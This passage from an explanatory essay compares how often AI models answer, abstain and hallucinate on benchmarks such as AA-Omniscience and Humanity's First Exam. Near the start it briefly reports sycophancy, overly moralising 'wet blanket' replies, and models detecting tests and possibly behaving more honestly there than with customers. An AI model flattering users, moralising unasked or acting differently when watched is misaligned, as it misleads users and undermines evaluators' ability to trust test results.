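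Honesty training can worsen a model's tone. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 showed markedly less hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) than Sonnet 4.6. But it also found that Sonnet 5 gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which discourage, dismiss or moralise too much.

*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the newest pair as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the summary of training in their system card does not differ meaningfully from earlier ones. It also quotes the results of a biology trial, in which Anthropic judged the model "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" because it overrated minor variations on existing work. This looks like a failure of judgment rather than honesty. If the model really does rate a small variation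 as new, it is being honest when it calls it new, and the remedy would be to improve its judgment.

Models can also increasingly detect when they are being tested. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5's internal state largely distinguishes tests from real use, although the effect on its behaviour has so far been modest. OpenAI asks readers to interpret its alignment results with the same problem in mind. A model that discloses that its search tool is broken in a test might not do so with a customer, so the conversations users flagged are a useful check on the artificial tests.

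### The objection that preferences are data too

Developers collect, clean and buy preference pairs like any other training data. Someone who thinks better data is enough could therefore count every success of preference training as a success for data.

But a preference label sets a goal for the model's behaviour rather than recording a fact. Two possible replies to the question about Kalai's birthday are "15 June" and "I don't know". Anyone can look up whether the date is right, but no reference work settles how a developer should rank a guess that has a 30% chance of being right against an admission of ignorance. The maker of a quiz game might prefer the guess, and a hospital would want the admission, so the two could label the pair in opposite ways even if they agreed on every fact.

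Data and training objectives are harder to separate in work such as Tian's, where an error in Wikipedia could distort the ranking of answers. But someone first had to decide to rank answers by accuracy rather than length or friendliness, and would have had to even if Wikipedia had no errors.

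## What current models show about knowledge and guessing

If false answers came mainly from gaps in knowledge, the models that answer the most questions correctly should also guess least. AA-Omniscience can test this because it separately measures how often a model is right and how often it gives a wrong answer when it could have abstained.

Jackson and colleagues launched the test in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health, business and software engineering. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed ambiguous ones. The team also tried the questions on models from many companies to make sure the set was hard. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, while 25 counts as partly right and 28.0 as wrong.

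Models answer without documents or web search and are instructed to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. The net score subtracts a point for each wrong answer and nothing for abstaining, which puts Kalai and colleagues' confidence threshold at 50%. A model that abstained on every question would have scored 0 and placed fourth among the 36 models at launch. The model that abstained most still attempted 42% of the questions.

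### The first results

Only Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 scored above zero at launch. The table compares two of them with GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published figures.

| | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 48% |
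| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 were equally accurate, but GPT-5 gave about ten more wrong answers per hundred questions. Haiku answered fewer than half as many questions correctly as either of them, but it also gave the fewest wrong answers of the four models. In their launch announcement, Jackson and colleagues report that larger models tended to be more accurate, but that Llama 3.1 405B had a higher net score than larger versions of Kimi K2 because it guessed less.

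### The October 2026 revision

Version 1.1 of the test leaves out questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it. Scores from the two versions therefore can't be compared to tell whether a model has improved.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had an accuracy of 50%, a hallucination rate of 15% and a net score of 42 on the old version of the test. Four weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 48%, 4% and 46 for Argon on version 1.1. Dropping questions that Argon got right could not have lowered its hallucination rate, which is calculated only from the questions it didn't get right, so something else about the test or the model must have changed too. The hallucination rate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra barely changed, from 51% to 50%.

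The older results are still useful for comparing models. Argon and GPT-6 Astra had almost the same net score, 42 and 43, but Astra got 63% of the questions right and guessed on about half of the rest, while Argon got fewer right and seldom guessed.

Argon was also 5 points less accurate than an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. It may still have known at least as much, because lucky guesses also count toward accuracy.

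### The standings in December 2026

In early December, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest reasoning setting has the highest accuracy (79%) and the highest net score (67), according to Artificial Analysis. The difference between the two figures means it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly. It fails to get 21% right, so its hallucination rate is about 12 ÷ 21, or 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

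Gemini 4 Carbon with medium reasoning and Gemini 4 Argon with high reasoning have the lowest hallucination rates, both at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a Liquid AI model small enough to run on a phone, is next at 8%.

These three models differ widely in how much they know. Argon's accuracy is 48%. Carbon's at the medium setting must be at least 45%, because Voss describes its rate, 4.2% before rounding, as the lowest among models that reach that level. Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 7% for LFM3-1.7B on the test's public questions. Those questions are a fair guide to the whole set, because net scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points across 86 models.

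The table adds late-October results for Claude Opus 5.5 and for Carbon at its high setting. Some entries are calculated from the published figures, and the last column ignores partly right answers.

| | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score | Wrong ÷ attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 50% | 48 | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 5% | 11% | 54 | 7% |
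| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% | 46 | 4% |
| LFM3-1.7B, public questions | 7% | 7% | 7% | 0.5 | 48% |

Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, net score and hallucination rate. It resembles the hypothetical model C described at the start, which could answer many questions correctly and almost never abstained. Opus 5.5 has a lower hallucination rate than Fable 5.2 but gives more wrong answers, because it can't answer as many questions correctly. LFM3-1.7B has a very low hallucination rate, but almost half of the answers it gives are wrong, and its net score is barely better than it would get by abstaining on every question.

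Errors in the answer key would also count most heavily against a model like Fable 5.2. If 3% of the reference answers were wrong, as is suspected for SimpleQA, those errors could account for up to a quarter of the model's wrong answers.

The models' ranking also depends on the penalty for wrong answers. With 3 points off for each one, which suits a confidence threshold of 75%, Fable 5.2, Carbon and Argon would score about 43, 43 and 42, too close to rank using rounded figures. With 9 points off, Argon would lead with about 30, followed by Carbon with 13 and Fable 5.2 with −29. This assumes that the models would give the same answers under a harsher rule, but they might well abstain more, as the models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment did when the stated penalty rose.

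### What the comparison can and can't explain

LFM3-1.7B shows that a model can know little and still have a low hallucination rate, because it can abstain when it doesn't know the answer. Fable 5.2 has the widest knowledge in the standings, yet it gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it doesn't get right, instead of abstaining.

Knowledge still matters a lot to users. The most accurate model at launch, Grok 4, was wrong on about 39% of the questions, while Fable 5.2 is wrong on about 12% of a revised set that leaves out the easiest questions. The two sets can't be compared exactly, but removing easy questions can hardly explain such a large improvement. Fable 5.2's hallucination rate is only slightly lower than Grok 4's, so most of the improvement comes from extra right answers. If better data made Fable 5.2 more knowledgeable, this is fairly good evidence for the weak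 version of the data claim.

That condition is hard to check because the companies' models differ in data, size and rewards all at once, so the standings show only correlations, and only for a handful of companies.

Comparisons within one company are somewhat better. Carbon's hallucination rate is 4% at medium reasoning and 11% at high reasoning. If Google uses the same weights for both settings, as developers normally do, the training data is identical and the difference comes from how long the model reasons before it answers. More reasoning doesn't always raise the rate. Fable 5.2's rate stays between roughly 57% and 59% across its three highest settings.

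Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-8B-A1B* describes an earlier small model that got an extra stage of reinforcement learning to encourage it to abstain on questions beyond its reliable knowledge. Interfaze's *LFM2.5 8B A1B* compares the model's results with its predecessor's. Accuracy rose only from 7.3% to 8.7%, but the hallucination rate fell from 92.5% to 36.5%. Wrong answers fell from about 86% to 33% of all questions.

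Liquid AI had also expanded the pretraining and taught the model to reason, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the reward. But the model got only about one more question in a hundred right, while its wrong answers fell by 52 in a hundred, so newly learned answers can't have replaced more than a few of those errors. The larger pretraining run might still have helped by making the model better at recognising unfamiliar questions.

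Liquid AI's comparison of LFM3-1.7B with five other small models supports the same conclusion. LFM3-1.7B has both the lowest accuracy and the lowest hallucination rate of the six. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 4B has the highest accuracy, 15.7%, and the highest hallucination rate, 86.4%. The larger Qwen3.5 9B has slightly lower accuracy than the 4B model, 13.2%, and a much lower hallucination rate, 47.4%. Some of the 4B model's lead in accuracy probably comes from lucky guesses.

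A small model that abstains this often is of little use as a standalone reference, but it may work well with a search engine. Jackson and colleagues suggest this use for models with little knowledge and low hallucination rates, because a model that detects when it lacks an answer can send the question to a search tool. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, LFM3-1.7B scores 7.2% without tools and 13.9% with them.

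### Errors on easy questions

The questions in AA-Omniscience cover facts that usually only an expert would know. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026, instead has 544 simple prompts in families of four closely related versions. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

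Researchers usually score such a test by counting right answers on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also used a much stricter measure: a model passes a family only if it gets every version right on every repeated try. Of the 18 models they tested, the best five got 96–98% right on a single try and 100% when one success in several tries was enough, but passed an average of only 85.8% of the families on the strict measure. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

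Missing facts probably don't explain these failures. The picture shows how many mugs have no steam, and a model that counts them correctly on one try evidently can do the task. Errors that appear on some tries but not others resemble the confabulations Farquhar and colleagues describe, and deleting false pages from the training text wouldn't prevent them.

Most of the wrong answers were mistakes of perception. Kelly and colleagues classed 73% as visual. Misjudging a position, direction or path accounted for 31%, and miscounting objects for 23%, according to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. Longer reasoning helped much less with these mistakes than with problems in text. Adding more practice pictures to the training data might help, but they would train a skill rather than supply a missing fact.

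The failures are also less common in everyday use than one might infer from the scores. Kelly and colleagues built each family around a prompt that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries. Each prompt also had to be one that would seem absurd for an advanced model to fail. They picked the prompts in May and June 2026, so newer models may have different weak spots. Google is offering $50,000 in prizes to people who find more.
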